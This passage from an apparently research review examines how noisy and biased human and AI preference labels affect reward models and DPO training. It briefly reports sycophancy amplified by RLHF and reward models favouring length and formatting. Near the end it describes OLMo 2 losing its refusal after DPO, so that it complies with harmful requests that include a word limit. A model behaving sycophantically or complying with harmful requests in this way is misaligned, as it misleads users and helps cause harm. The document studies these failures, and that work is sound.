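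The researchers also compared prompts in PluriHarms that ask for the same thing in different words. About 24% of raters scored two requests for dangerous instructions on running a nuclear reactor more than 30 points apart. The figure was 22% for two questions about finding weaknesses in software and 5% for two plain questions about Goldman Sachs executives. Technical wording seems to make judgments less stable.

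By that measure the reactor and software pairs look about equally noisy, but their averages differ. The two software questions averaged 48.2 and 49.3, so the individual swings nearly cancelled out. The reactor requests averaged 79.6 and 64.7, with the higher score going to the version that mentioned "ignoring alarms". More raters would give a steadier average for the software questions, whereas for the reactor requests they would mostly confirm the 15-point gap. (Someone could argue that the two reactor requests do differ in harm. One researcher decided which prompts were equivalent.)

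*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* found that drawing only from the more consistent half of raters changed the majority harm label for 17 of 150 PluriHarms prompts (11.3%). Labels came from repeatedly drawing five raters per prompt, applying a cut-off of 50 to decide whether each rating meant "harmful", and taking the majority. Drawing only from the less consistent half changed the label for 11 prompts (7.3%). The abstract reports that filtering out highly inconsistent annotators flips the label for 18.6% of prompts. That figure comes from PluriHarms alone and appears to combine the two counts, which total 28 prompts (18.7%), although the second count comes from removing the more consistent raters.

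Even that rate is probably higher than developers would see in ordinary data, because Li and colleagues filled PluriHarms with borderline prompts. They aimed to put 64% of the prompts near the middle of the harm scale, where the majority judgment can easily change.

This analysis calls raters "inconsistent" if their scores vary a lot within one theme, such as privacy, compared with random groups of their own scores. A careful rater who distinguishes mild privacy questions from serious ones could therefore count as inconsistent. The more consistent half of raters scored prompts about 13 points more harmful on average, so filtering out the other half would make the labels stricter. Without trusted labels, nobody can tell whether the stricter labels would be more accurate.

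### Choice blindness

Wu also tested how firmly the crowdworkers held the preferences they reported. Each of the 50 participants compared 20 pairs of HH-RLHF responses. After half of the choices, a new page showed the selected response by itself and asked for a written justification. On four of the 20 trials, the page secretly showed the rejected response instead, labeled as the participant's choice.

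Participants objected in only 9% of these 200 trials, and 39 of the 50 never objected. Psychologists call this effect choice blindness. In an earlier experiment, people choosing between photographs of faces noticed 13% of the swaps. Some of Wu's participants defended the response they had turned down. One had chosen an explanation of how the planet Venus came to be linked with the name "morning star" for Lucifer. The participant then praised the swapped response, which described Lucifer as a planet, as "specific and accurate".

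The 91% of swaps that went unreported is not a noise rate, because each swap came after the participant had chosen and so doesn't show whether the choice was right. Normal annotation tasks also contain no swaps. Some participants noticed more than they wrote down. The study counted a swap as detected only if participants explicitly said in their justification that they had not selected that response, but 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps, in some cases only in a questionnaire afterwards. A slight preference between two similar answers is also easy to forget.

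The experiment casts doubt on checking labels by asking annotators to explain their choices and treating a sensible explanation as a sign of a considered label. When participants missed a swap, their explanations were about as long as the genuine ones and took about as long to write.

### Length, confidence, agreement and difficulty

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists biases towards long answers and fluent but wrong ones among the common sources of error in preference data, but gives no measurements of either. The evidence for a bias towards confident tone is stronger than for one towards length, because Hosking and colleagues deliberately varied the tone, whereas the mouse-tracking study only observed how annotators read.

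Difficulty probably makes both biases worse. Suppose an annotator knows the right answer with probability k, and otherwise picks the longer response with probability b. When the longer response is wrong, the annotator picks it with probability (1 − k)b. If b is 0.8, the error rate on such pairs is 8% for easy questions (k = 0.9) and 56% for hard ones (k = 0.3), so most labels on the hard pairs favor the wrong response. An annotator who guesses evenly (b = 0.5) is never wrong more than half the time, however hard the question, so in this simple model most labels are wrong only when the question is hard and the annotator prefers longer responses.

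Agreement with the user could work in the same way. If the user asking about Everest says they think the answer is 85 °C, an annotator who doesn't know may prefer the response that confirms it. Training on such labels would encourage sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Wu cites *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadé and Procaccia, 2026) for the claim that RLHF can amplify this tendency when preference data contain labeller bias. That claim is about the effect of biased labels and doesn't establish how often annotators reward agreement.

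A developer with trusted labels can test for any of these patterns by splitting the sample. To test for length bias, the developer compares the error rate on pairs where the worse response is longer with the rate on pairs where the better response is longer. Random flips give roughly equal rates, but the annotator in the example above would err on 56% of hard pairs when the worse response is longer and 14% when the better one is.

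### A scoring fault in UltraFeedback

Software can also produce systematic errors. In UltraFeedback, GPT-4 critiqued each response, gave it an overall score, and rated it separately on the four qualities that *Helpful or Safe?* describes. Staff at Argilla, a data-annotation company, read the highest-scoring responses and noticed that some had a score of 10, the maximum, but a highly negative critique. They found hundreds of these cases, reported a bug to the data set's developers, and later narrowed the problem down to about 2,000 examples.

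UltraFeedback has about 64,000 prompts, so the fault affects at most about 3% of them. But every one of these errors gives a poor response the top score, which will usually make it the chosen response. Scoring more responses with the same faulty process would presumably have added more errors of the same kind.

According to Argilla, while the fault was being repaired, the company also replaced the overall score with the average of the four separate ratings, which changed the chosen response in about half of the examples. Wu writes that correcting the fault changed the preferred response in nearly half of all examples, but 2,000 faulty examples are far too few to explain that many changes. Most must come from the switch in scoring method. The overall score and the average often favor different responses, even though GPT-4 supplied the numbers for both.

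## Does adding preference pairs make reward models worse?

Reward models often stop improving when developers add raw preference pairs, but there is much less evidence that the extra pairs make them worse. In one large experiment with 12 million uncurated pairs, performance plateaued. The clearest decline comes from small simulated robot tasks, where most of the label errors were not systematic. With 15 million pairs built from forum votes, the result depended on the size of the model and on who judged it.

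### Twelve million uncurated pairs

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues at Skywork AI (2025) collected 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources. Language models wrote at least part of the text in over 99% of the pairs. The team used the pairs to train reward models with up to 8 billion parameters and measured the models' average accuracy on several public benchmarks.

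Their experiment on data quantity used an early version of the collection with 16 million pairs. They started from a seed set of about 80,000 pairs and added more in stages, training a new reward model at each stage on all the pairs gathered so far. One series of models used the added pairs with their original labels, and another used only pairs whose labels had passed checks by people and language models. In the final and largest stage, adding 12 million pairs with their original labels left the model no better than the one trained on the seed set alone. The models trained on checked pairs kept improving, and they improved most in that stage.

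The raw series plateaued. Curated data produced steady gains on the same benchmarks, so a ceiling on benchmark scores doesn't explain the plateau.

The experiment also shows a quality gap. During its main training run, a preliminary 8-billion-parameter model overtook the previous best open reward model after about 290,000 curated pairs, or 1.8% of the set. The older model had 70 billion parameters. That result alone says little about labels, because the two models also differ in their starting point and training data. But the older model averaged about 73.5, and in a separate experiment the seed model averaged 71.0. So 290,000 curated pairs seem to have done more for the reward model than 12 million raw ones. (The 1.8% is a point on one run's curve. The team did not train a separate model on a chosen 1.8% of the data.)

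Wrong labels may not explain the whole difference, because the curated and raw series also differ in size and prompts. Curation removed many pairs, and in the earlier stages it favoured pairs similar to those the current model got wrong. To isolate the effect of the labels, the team would have needed a third series that used the curated pairs with their original labels.

The source of the data also changed between stages. The earlier stages used all the human-labelled pairs, which left mostly machine-labelled pairs for the last one, much like the team in the ratings example that starts with experts and scales up with cheaper labels. The researchers also used one learning rate for all their 8-billion-parameter models during development, and a rate that suits 80,000 pairs may not suit 12 million.

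Nobody measured how many of the 12 million labels were wrong, or whether the errors followed a pattern. Random flips alone probably don't explain the plateau, since the reward models of Aouad and colleagues kept improving despite a lot of random noise. Other possible causes are systematic errors, pairs that repeat what was already in the seed set, and conflicting standards among the 40 sources. Liu and colleagues report a hint of the effect of conflicting standards from early experiments, in which reward models trained on a mixture of opposite preferences tended to learn irrelevant cues such as text format. The team considered this finding too preliminary for the main paper.

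### Pooling 39 data sets

The same team trained one reward model on each of 39 open preference data sets, and one on all of them combined. The model trained on the combined data had an average score of 68.9, while the best model trained on a single data set had 69.4. Liu and colleagues take this as further evidence that simply adding more preference pairs does not improve a reward model.

The difference is too small to show that pooling did harm. In another of their experiments, reward models trained on three comparable subsets of data differed by up to 0.6 points. The highest of 39 scores is also likely to be partly due to luck. The pool beat 36 of the 39 data sets and tied with another, so a developer who didn't know in advance which was best would have done well to combine them.

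One of the 39 consists of harmlessness comparisons from HH-RLHF. A reward model trained on it alone agreed with people's choices between chatbot answers only 41.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The labels may still correctly identify the less harmful answer, which is often not the one a user prefers. The model trained on the pool, which included these comparisons, agreed with people 65.5% of the time.

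### Pairs with negative preference strength

A data set can help overall even if some of its pairs teach the wrong preference. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, looked for such pairs in HH-RLHF. They trained ten reward models on the same pairs in different random orders. For each pair, they then calculated

preference strength = the average over the ten models of r(chosen) − r(rejected).

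A negative preference strength means that the models, on average, score the rejected response higher. A value near zero means that they barely distinguish the two. In one pair with a strength of 0.0027, the user asks for help with an outdoor running routine. The chosen response asks what kind of running the user is interested in, and the rejected one asks what kind of program the user is looking for. In another pair, with a strength of 9.16, the user asks for a singer's home address, and the chosen response refuses while the rejected one supplies it.

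About a quarter of the training pairs had negative strength, even though all ten models had trained on those labels. To check whether the labels were wrong, the researchers had GPT-4 relabel a separate validation set, which they sorted by strength into groups of 500. GPT-4 agreed with 95.6% of the original labels in the group with the highest strength, 54.4% in the group near zero and 16.4% in the group with the lowest. GPT-4 can also mislabel pairs, but the measure seems to find labels that a second judge would reverse.

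They divided the training pairs into ten equal slices by strength and trained a reward model on each. Models trained on either of the two weakest slices did worse than guessing on the validation set. Models trained on the next two were right about half the time, and those trained on the remaining six did much better. Wang and colleagues conclude that the weakest 20% of pairs harm the reward model.

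The experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion, because each model was trained on only one slice. In practice, the weakest slices would be mixed with the other 80% of the data, where they may do much less harm. If every label in the weakest fifth is wrong and the errors are random flips, the overall flip rate is only 0.2, which slows learning without reversing any preference. The slices show that some pairs are far more useful than others, but not that performance plateaus or declines as pairs are added.

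The below-chance scores also don't show that the errors are systematic. If someone flipped 20% of the labels in a clean data set at random, ten models trained on the result would still mostly learn the right preferences, so they would give the flipped pairs negative strength. Sorting by strength would then gather those pairs in the weakest slices, and a model trained on those slices would learn the preferences backwards.

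Like Cleanlab, this measure can miss systematic errors, because the ten models may learn them from the labels and give the mislabelled pairs high strength. Wang and colleagues found that the tenth of the data with the highest strength was not the best tenth to train on. They suspect those pairs contain simple surface patterns, which a model can learn without learning much about quality.

Their longer training runs show again why the labels in the test set matter. On the original validation labels, a standard reward model outperformed versions trained after the team had flipped or softened the suspect labels, so a developer with only that validation set would have kept the standard model. Its accuracy on those labels peaked at around 4,500 training steps and then fell. On GPT-4's labels, the standard model's accuracy fluctuated a lot, while the corrected versions' accuracy held steady.

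### A decline in simulated robots

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, found a case where results got worse as they added noisy pairs. In their three simulated tasks, a robot arm reaches for a target, feeds a person with a spoon or scratches an itch. A formula defines the true reward for each task, so they could introduce known kinds of label error and measure the outcome exactly. They trained a small neural network on pairs of recorded attempts, then used reinforcement learning to train a robot controller to maximise the network's reward.

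The training sets contained 780, 7,140 and 52,326 pairs, made by pairing 40, 120 and 324 recorded attempts in every possible way. The data were therefore less varied than the pair counts suggest. The largest set had 67 times as many pairs as the smallest but only about eight times as many attempts.

This lack of variety caused problems even when every label was correct. Reward models trained on 52,326 correctly labelled pairs did well on new pairs of recorded attempts, but controllers trained using those reward models often failed.

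| Task | Reward model's test accuracy | Success rate, learned reward | Success rate, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In the feeding task, nearly all the recorded attempts approached the person's mouth from the front. The reward model learned to reward moving the spoon in that direction, and the data contained little evidence that the spoon should stop at the mouth. The controller learned to move the spoon towards the head and even behind it.

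The researchers then simulated four kinds of imperfect user. The "stochastic" user chooses at random with the odds given by the Bradley-Terry model, so it errs mainly on close pairs. The "mistakes" user flips 10% of labels regardless of content. The "myopic" user gives too little weight to the early part of an attempt. The "skip" user gives no label when both attempts are poor. Only the myopic user makes systematic errors in the sense used here, since the skip user omits labels but doesn't get any wrong.

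Imperfect users led to much worse controllers, but the reward models' test accuracy stayed high. With the stochastic and skip users, test accuracy was at least as high as with perfect labels.

With the stochastic user, increasing the number of pairs from 7,140 to 52,326 made the results worse, although the share of wrong labels hardly changed (2.7% and 2.9%). Validation accuracy did not reveal the decline. Tien and colleagues report that some reward models with a validation accuracy of 0.995 led to worse behaviour than others that were trained on less data and scored 0.985.

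This is a decline in the strict sense if one judges a reward model by the behaviour it produces, although the extra data improved its accuracy on held-out pairs. But it is weak evidence about systematic label noise, because the stochastic user's errors are exactly the kind that the Bradley-Terry model assumes, and they should average out with enough varied data.

Another possible cause is the learning rate, which the researchers tuned only on the middle-sized set to save computing time. It may have suited the largest set less well. On the reaching task, the true reward also fell at the largest size when all the labels were correct, so label noise cannot have caused the whole effect.

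Tien and colleagues suggest that noisy labels produce reward models that fit the training data well but are inaccurate in other situations, and that reinforcement learning then drives the robot into those situations. They tested this on the feeding task by measuring the distance between each learned reward function and the true one, where 0 means the two are equivalent. In situations covered by the training data, the reward model trained on noisy labels was closer to the true reward than one trained on perfect labels (0.136 against 0.165). But in the situations that arose during reinforcement learning, it was further away (0.164 against 0.130).

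The reaching task fits this explanation less well. The researchers estimated how far each controller strayed from the situations in the training data. At 7,140 pairs, controllers strayed further with noisy labels than with perfect ones (8.9 against 6.8), but at 52,326 pairs they strayed slightly less with noisy labels (6.7 against 7.4). So straying further can't easily explain why more noisy data made things worse.

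The robot experiments show that a decline can happen without any drop in test accuracy, but they are weak evidence of how often it happens in language models. Reward models for chatbots start from language models pretrained on a great deal of text, and their preference data are far more varied than 324 attempts at one task.

### Fifteen million forum votes

In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested much larger amounts of data on language models. The researchers, mostly from Alibaba's Qwen team, paired answers to the same question on StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer forums, and labelled the answer with more votes as chosen. They trained models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on about 15 million of these pairs, showing each pair to a model only once.

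They tracked the models on 12 test sets of three kinds. In the adversarial tests, the worse response looks good but contains an error, leaves something out or strays from the topic, much like the long answer about Everest. In the objective tests, the researchers could check which response was right, for example by running code. In the subjective tests, the labels record the choices of chatbot users, trained annotators or GPT-4. They measured the loss, which is low when a model gives the labelled choice a high probability.

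| Tests | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion | 72 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial (3) | Loss falls with more data | Falls | Falls |
| Objective (6) | No useful gain on any | Falls slightly on some, rises on harder ones | Falls on all |
| Subjective (3) | Levels off or rises | Levels off or rises | Levels off or rises |

On objective tests, whether adding preference pairs helps can depend on the model. The same forum votes raised the 7-billion-parameter model's loss on a hard coding test and a set of graduate-level science questions, but lowered the largest model's loss on both. A developer who had tried only the smaller model might have blamed the labels for the higher loss.

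A reward model's loss can rise without the model making more mistakes. Suppose a model agrees with 60% of the labels, and its scores for the two responses in each pair always differ by 1. Its average loss is 0.71. If the gap grows to 2, the loss rises to 0.93, although the model still agrees with the same 60%. The model has only become more confident, including where it disagrees with the labels.

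The researchers also divided the forum pairs by length. Early in training, the model was right on 82% of pairs in which the chosen answer was longer and 57% of pairs in which it was shorter. As training went on, accuracy stayed about the same on the first group and rose on the second. Votes correlated with length, but the early model relied on length more than the voters did, and more data reduced this bias. This is the reverse of the example in which a model starts with the right rule and learns to copy an exception. If voters had favoured length more strongly than the early model, more data would presumably have made the bias worse.

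The forum the votes came from mattered a great deal. Trained on 800,000 pairs from a single forum, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 71.7 over five benchmark scores with StackExchange, 62.3 with Reddit and 62.8 with Quora. The winning margin made very little difference, with an average of 70.3 for pairs one or two votes apart and 70.7 for pairs at least 11 votes apart. If narrow wins are less reliable labels, as one might expect, most of the additional errors probably behave like random flips, which need not do much harm in a large data set.

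### When judges prefer longer answers

*WorldPM* suggests that scores on the subjective tests failed to improve partly because some of the judges like long, heavily formatted answers. As a model relies less on length, it will disagree with these judges more often.

To test this, the researchers adjusted the scores for length and for formatting such as lists, headers and bold text. The adjustment made a large difference on labels from chatbot users and GPT-4, but hardly any on labels from trained annotators, whose work had gone through strict quality checks. With the adjustment, the largest model generally beat the 7-billion-parameter one, but training on more pairs still brought no improvement, which the researchers call an open question. Growing overconfidence can't explain this, because the adjustment also rescales the scores. Other differences in taste might explain it, since the researchers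 controlled only for length and formatting.

Another experiment used the reward models to pick the best of 256 chatbot responses to each prompt, and AI judges then graded the picks. On the AlpacaEval test, the largest reward model's picks scored best after only 600,000 pairs and scored worse with more. On Arena-Hard, they kept improving until about 10 million. The reward models picked shorter responses as pairs were added. The Arena-Hard judge is told to consider whether an answer is concise, while the AlpacaEval judge is told only to choose the output that is best from a human perspective, and AlpacaEval scores closely followed length.

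Liu and colleagues note that their plateau is partly consistent with these findings, which they summarise as scale helping with objective preferences but not subjective ones. The parallel is loose, because "objective" and "subjective" in *WorldPM* describe the tests, while the training pairs all come from the same forums. Liu and colleagues also estimate that about three quarters of their own pairs concern objective preferences, so subjectivity alone would not explain why 12 million of them brought no gain.

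Reward models learned something useful about people's preferences from the forum votes, even though results on the subjective tests were flat. *WorldPM* fine-tuned two 72-billion-parameter models on about 7,000 carefully annotated pairs. The model that had first trained on the forum votes agreed with chatbot users on 66.7% of pairs, against 64.8% for the other. On one of the adversarial tests, it scored 89.8% against 83.1%.

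## Why do reward models often look unharmed by flipped labels?

When researchers flip preference labels at random, reward models often lose little accuracy until about a third of the labels are wrong. At these rates, the better response in every pair is still more likely to be labeled as preferred, and accuracy measures only whether the model scores the better response higher. This result is the main evidence against the view that label noise does serious damage, but it covers only random flips. Flips that target particular kinds of pairs often do more harm at the same rate, though some do less.

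### Random flips and accuracy

Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, randomly swapped the chosen and rejected responses in four preference data sets. They trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters on the altered data, then tested them on held-out pairs and on RewardBench, a public benchmark of pairs with a known better response. They conclude that flipping labels has no effect on performance until 30–40% of the labels are flipped.

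That conclusion is too strong for the held-out pairs. With 30% of labels flipped, the models kept between 78.9% and 95.4% of their peak accuracy, but these figures understate the damage because guessing already gets half the pairs right. A model whose accuracy falls from 70% to 66.5% keeps 95% of its accuracy but loses more than a sixth of its lead over guessing. The lowest figure, 78.9%, came from a 7-billion-parameter model trained on HH-RLHF. If its peak accuracy was 70%, the flips reduced it to about 55%.

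The models also became less confident as the flip rate rose. Their predicted probability that the chosen response wins moved towards 0.5, as the flip formula predicts. According to Shen and colleagues, the models are robust because flips make their predictions less certain without reversing them.

Calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right, even improved for UltraFeedback, falling from 0.183 with the original labels to 0.086 with 30% flipped. The original model was probably overconfident on the benchmark, and the flips happened to reduce its confidence. This doesn't mean that the flips made the model better. As Shen and colleagues point out, a useless model that gave every response a 50% chance of winning would have no calibration error.

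Many data sets may also contain more labels than a reward model needs. At a flip rate of 0.3, detecting a small lead takes about six times as many labels, so a flipped data set is about as informative as 16% of the original. Depending on the model, 10–25% of HH-RLHF was enough to reach 95% of full-set accuracy, so the loss should be small. Surplus labels can't be the whole explanation, though, because HH-RLHF had the largest proportional loss of the four data sets in three of the four models. Shen and colleagues suspect that its labels were noisier to begin with, in which case the flips added to many existing errors.

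### What accuracy misses

Wu ran a similar experiment on all the training pairs in HH-RLHF, using DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2-2B (2 billion). Wu measured accuracy and the reward margin, which is the average of r(chosen) − r(rejected) on test pairs. The margin halved when swaps reached 16.3% of labels for DeBERTa and 32.6% for Gemma. DeBERTa's accuracy changed much less.

| Labels swapped at random | Fall in DeBERTa's accuracy | Test pairs where its choice changed |
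|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 points | 11.3% |
| 30% | 4.5 points | 20.4% |
| 50% | 17.4 points | 43.7% |

Most of the changed choices don't affect overall accuracy because they cancel each other out. With 10% of labels flipped, about 6.1% of choices went from right to wrong and 5.2% from wrong to right, so accuracy fell by only 0.9 points. Some of these changes would probably occur between any two training runs, even with identical labels.

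Errors in the test labels also make the damage look smaller. If a quarter of the test labels are wrong at random, which is plausible for HH-RLHF, then by the flip formula every measured fall in accuracy is half the true one. The 4.5-point fall at 30% would then be a 9-point fall on correct labels.

Wu also reports that the correlation between reward and response length rises from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.39 with half of them swapped. But the 0.16 is a Pearson correlation, which measures how closely the scores follow a straight line, and the 0.39 is a Spearman correlation, which compares rankings. The Pearson correlation rises to 0.29 at 30% swaps and then falls to 0.15 at 50%. So the models seem to rely more on length as moderate noise increases, but the jump to 0.39 overstates the change. At 50%, the labels carry no information about which response is better or whether people like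 long ones, so any remaining preference for length presumably comes from the starting model or the training procedure.

### When a smaller margin matters

A smaller margin is not harmful in itself. Halving every score halves the margin without changing which response scores higher, and developers routinely rescale rewards before reinforcement learning. But random flips also shrink large margins proportionally more than small ones, which rescaling can't undo.

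Differences in score can matter for reinforcement learning even when the ranking is perfect. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a language model with several reward models, after putting their scores on the same scale, and measured the "true" reward with a separate, high-quality reward model. One of the reward models used for training ranked every pair correctly but gave similar scores to most responses the language model was likely to write. The true reward rose more slowly with this model than with less accurate ones, which correctly ranked 59–66% of pairs of the language model's own responses.

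Razin and colleagues also prove that the time needed for a given improvement grows as the variance of the reward model's scores shrinks. Accuracy still matters in longer training, where the gains from a less accurate reward model level off sooner and may reverse. These experiments show that accuracy can miss a property that affects training speed, but none of them involved flipped labels, so they don't show that label noise slows training.

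*Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) trains language models with extra labels that record which of two preference pairs shows the stronger preference. When the researchers flipped half of these extra labels at random, which removed all their information, one version's test accuracy rose slightly, but its output quality, measured by win rate against other responses, fell.

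For a reward model that only picks the best of several responses, the order of the scores is all that matters. Wu tested this use too. For each of 200 prompts, reward models trained with different shares of swapped labels picked from up to 64 responses, and the model trained on the original labels scored their picks. The gain over a random pick was 0.335 with the original labels, shrank as swaps increased, and disappeared at 50%. Yet every reward model gave its own picks higher scores as the number of responses grew, so a developer watching only those scores would see steady improvement. (At 50% swaps, a test of accuracy would also have revealed the problem, because it had fallen to the level of guessing.)

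### Flips that target particular pairs

Pan and colleagues note that disagreement in real preference data is typically higher on complex or ambiguous prompts. To test whether it matters which pairs are mislabeled, Wu swapped 30% of labels in two further ways, either on the pairs with the largest reward margins ("easy" pairs) or on those with the smallest ("hard" pairs).

Swapping the labels on the hard pairs nearly eliminated the average margin in both models. It changed DeBERTa's choice on 40% of test pairs, almost as many as swapping half of all labels at random did. Swapping the labels on the easy pairs changed its choice on 23%, close to the 20.4% for random swaps at the same rate.

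Wu suggests that a reward model learns most from close pairs. This holds for correctly labelled pairs, because a pair has little effect on training once the model strongly favours the chosen response. But a swapped easy pair strongly contradicts the model's preference and should have a large effect, so it is surprising that these swaps did so little. The test is also harsher than human error, because it reversed every label on the hard pairs, whereas annotators who guess are right about half the time.

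*Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026) compared many more patterns of error in simulated control tasks. Its main experiments used RIME, a training method designed to withstand wrong labels, which accepts labels that roughly fit the current reward model's predictions and reverses some that strongly contradict them. The table shows the total true reward that a simulated running robot, HalfCheetah, earned after training with 40% wrong labels. With only 10% of labels wrong, chosen at random, it earned 652.

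| Pairs with flipped labels | Total reward |
|---|---|
| Random pairs | 308.5 |
| Pairs of similar movements | 270.3 |
| Pairs with very different joint forces | 114.4 |
| Pairs the reward model is least sure about | 2.2 |
| Pairs that are both similar and uncertain | 0.04 |

Errors on uncertain pairs probably do so much damage because they get past RIME's filter. If the reward model gives each movement about a 50% chance of winning, a wrong label doesn't contradict the model's prediction much.

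Across three tasks, patterned errors gave a lower reward than random flips in 83% of comparisons at a noise rate of 10%, 46% at 20%, 75% at 30% and 67% at 40%. Each condition had only five training runs, and their results often varied widely, so many of the smaller differences could be due to chance. RIME also frequently did worse than at least one method with no explicit defence against noise.

Some patterned errors did less harm than random flips. In a task where a robot arm presses a button, the reward at a 40% noise rate was 2,907 when errors were tied to the movement of the arm's tip, compared with 1,238 when labels were flipped at random. Li and colleagues suspect that RIME can easily detect such a simple pattern.

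An AI judge's errors can also do little harm. In a task of balancing a pole on a cart, a small vision-language model mislabelled 45.8% of pairs of images. The controller trained on its labels scored −201, compared with −2,237 for random flips at the same rate (scores closer to zero are better). Most of the judge's mistakes were on nearly identical images, where choosing the wrong one matters little. But a larger judge, which mislabelled only 7% of pairs, led to a score of −158, worse than the −22 for random flips at that rate, though the researchers ran the larger judges only once.

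Random flipping is often a mild kind of error, but not always the mildest. The artificial error patterns in these experiments determine which pairs get wrong labels, but unlike a length bias, they don't consistently favour one kind of behaviour.

### A "systematic shift" without a direction

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou et al., 2026) reports that its reward model is robust to "systematic shift noise". The researchers used HelpSteer2, in which annotators rate how much better one response is than another on a seven-level scale from −3 to +3. They either shifted labels by one level or replaced them with a random level, then measured average accuracy on RewardBench.

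| Labels altered | Shifted by one level | Replaced at random |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.843 | 0.843 |
| 25% | 0.828 | 0.804 |
| 50% | 0.829 | 0.757 |
| 75% | 0.808 | 0.722 |
| 100% | 0.846 | 0.532 |

Despite its name, the shift doesn't resemble annotator bias. Each altered label moves up or down with equal probability, whatever the responses contain, so the changes have no overall direction. They also never reverse a preference, because a label of +1 can become 0 or +2 but not −1. An annotator who favours long answers would push labels towards the longer response, and would sometimes reverse a slight preference.

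Random replacement is a harder test because, for any pair with a clear preference, three of the seven levels favour the wrong response and one is a tie. Replacing half the labels reverses about 21% of these preferences and turns another 7% into ties. Accuracy then fell by 8.6 points, more than the differences between the shifted versions and harder to attribute to variation between training runs.

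### Why natural data can give a different result

Shen and colleagues also trained reward models on increasing amounts of each data set, keeping the original labels. Adding pairs often didn't raise RewardBench scores and sometimes lowered them. Liu and colleagues found a plateau after adding 12 million uncurated pairs. Both results seem to conflict with the models' tolerance of random flips.

Flipping labels leaves the prompts, the responses and the size of the data set unchanged, while adding natural pairs can also bring in new topics or different labelling standards. A larger data set may still not cover what the benchmark tests. For example, Shen and colleagues found that pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF were particularly useful for RewardBench's safety questions, while UltraFeedback did best on its chat questions.

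Natural label errors can also be systematic. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that a reward model will probably learn biases caused by annotators' condition while they work, if those biases repeatedly favour certain kinds of wording. In one calculation, such a bias raises the probability of preferring a response from 0.50 to 0.53, which is a reward difference of only 0.12 under the Bradley-Terry model. The bias would barely affect accuracy, but reinforcement learning could still push the language model towards the favoured wording.

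An average accuracy score can hide a strong bias if few of the benchmark's pairs reveal it. Suppose a reward model always prefers long wrong answers, but these appear in only 4.5% of the test pairs. The bias can then lower accuracy by at most 4.5 points, the same drop DeBERTa showed when Wu swapped 30% of labels at random. Now suppose the reward model picks the best of 64 responses, and 2% of all responses are long wrong answers. About 73% of prompts will have at least one among the 64, and the model will favour it every time. Tien and colleagues' robot experiments also show that high accuracy on held-out pairs doesn't guarantee good behaviour once a reward model guides training.

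Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, introduced systematic label errors into 15,000 helpfulness pairs from HH-RLHF. In one version they flipped 6.56% of the labels to favour longer responses, and in another they flipped 4.17% to favour sycophantic ones. To find the flipped labels, they estimated how much each training pair affected a reward model's performance on a small validation set. For the length bias, this worked best when the validation set contained only pairs whose better response was short, and less well with a general set. But they didn't train a matching model on the same number of random flips, so their experiment can't show how much more damage the biased flips did than random ones would have.

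## What happens when mislabelled preferences train the language model itself?

Random label errors do little harm to a language model when they are rare, but a great deal as the error rate approaches one half. Preferences that repeatedly favour the same unwanted behaviour can do more specific damage. In one open model, about 8% of the training pairs accounted for much of a new tendency to answer harmful requests. It is less clear how many of those pairs were mislabelled, and some training data weaken a model's safeguards without containing any wrong labels.

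### How quality falls as random errors increase

Gao and colleagues, who collected the noise rates from earlier studies, also tested how noise affects DPO. A small language model (770 million parameters) wrote pairs of summaries of Reddit posts and pairs of chatbot replies, and a larger model (11 billion parameters) decided which response was better. The researchers treated the larger model's choices as correct, corrupted between 5% and 50% of them, and trained the small model on the resulting preferences. They measured its win rate, the share of prompts on which the larger model preferred the trained model's response to one from before DPO.

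Below 30% noise, another 10 points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40% noise, the same increase lowered it by 20–30 points. Training still helped at 45% noise, where the win rate was still above 50%. At 50% noise, the labels carried no information and the win rate fell below 50%, so training made the model worse.

The factor (1 − 2ε) in the flip formula may explain why the losses accelerate. An increase in ε from 10% to 20% reduces the factor by a quarter, while an increase from 40% to 50% reduces it to zero.

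Gao and colleagues compared random flips with two kinds of error that fall mostly on close pairs, and found that all three did similar harm at the same noise rate. They conclude that the harm depends on the rate of noise rather than its type. But none of their three types consistently favours a feature of the response, such as length or agreement with the user, so the experiment doesn't test the effect of systematic errors.

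### A safeguard that disappeared during DPO

Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* traces a real case of unwanted learning to individual preference pairs. Researchers at Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, examined OLMo 2, a family of language models from the research institute Ai2. Ai2 publishes its training data and saves copies of the models between training stages. The researchers compared the 7-billion-parameter model immediately before and after DPO. The earlier version had already been through supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example responses.

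Both versions refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor. When the same request ended with "(no more than 50 words)", the earlier version refused in all 100 attempts, but the later one complied in 95. The researchers found 120 harmful requests with similar constraints on length, tone or format in a collection of real chatbot conversations. Compliance with these requests rose sharply during DPO, and the effect was stronger in the 32-billion-parameter model.

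The DPO data contained about 378,000 pairs. Several models from a pool of 20 answered each prompt, and GPT-4o graded the answers. The highest-graded answer became the chosen response, and the rejected response was picked at random from the rest.

To find the pairs responsible, the researchers built a probe, here a direction in the model's activations rather than a trained classifier. They began with 150 harmful requests that the earlier version always refused and the later version answered only when a constraint was present. For each request, they fed the harmful answer and the refusal to the earlier version, averaged its activations over each response, and subtracted the refusal's average from the harmful answer's. The probe is the mean of these 150 differences.

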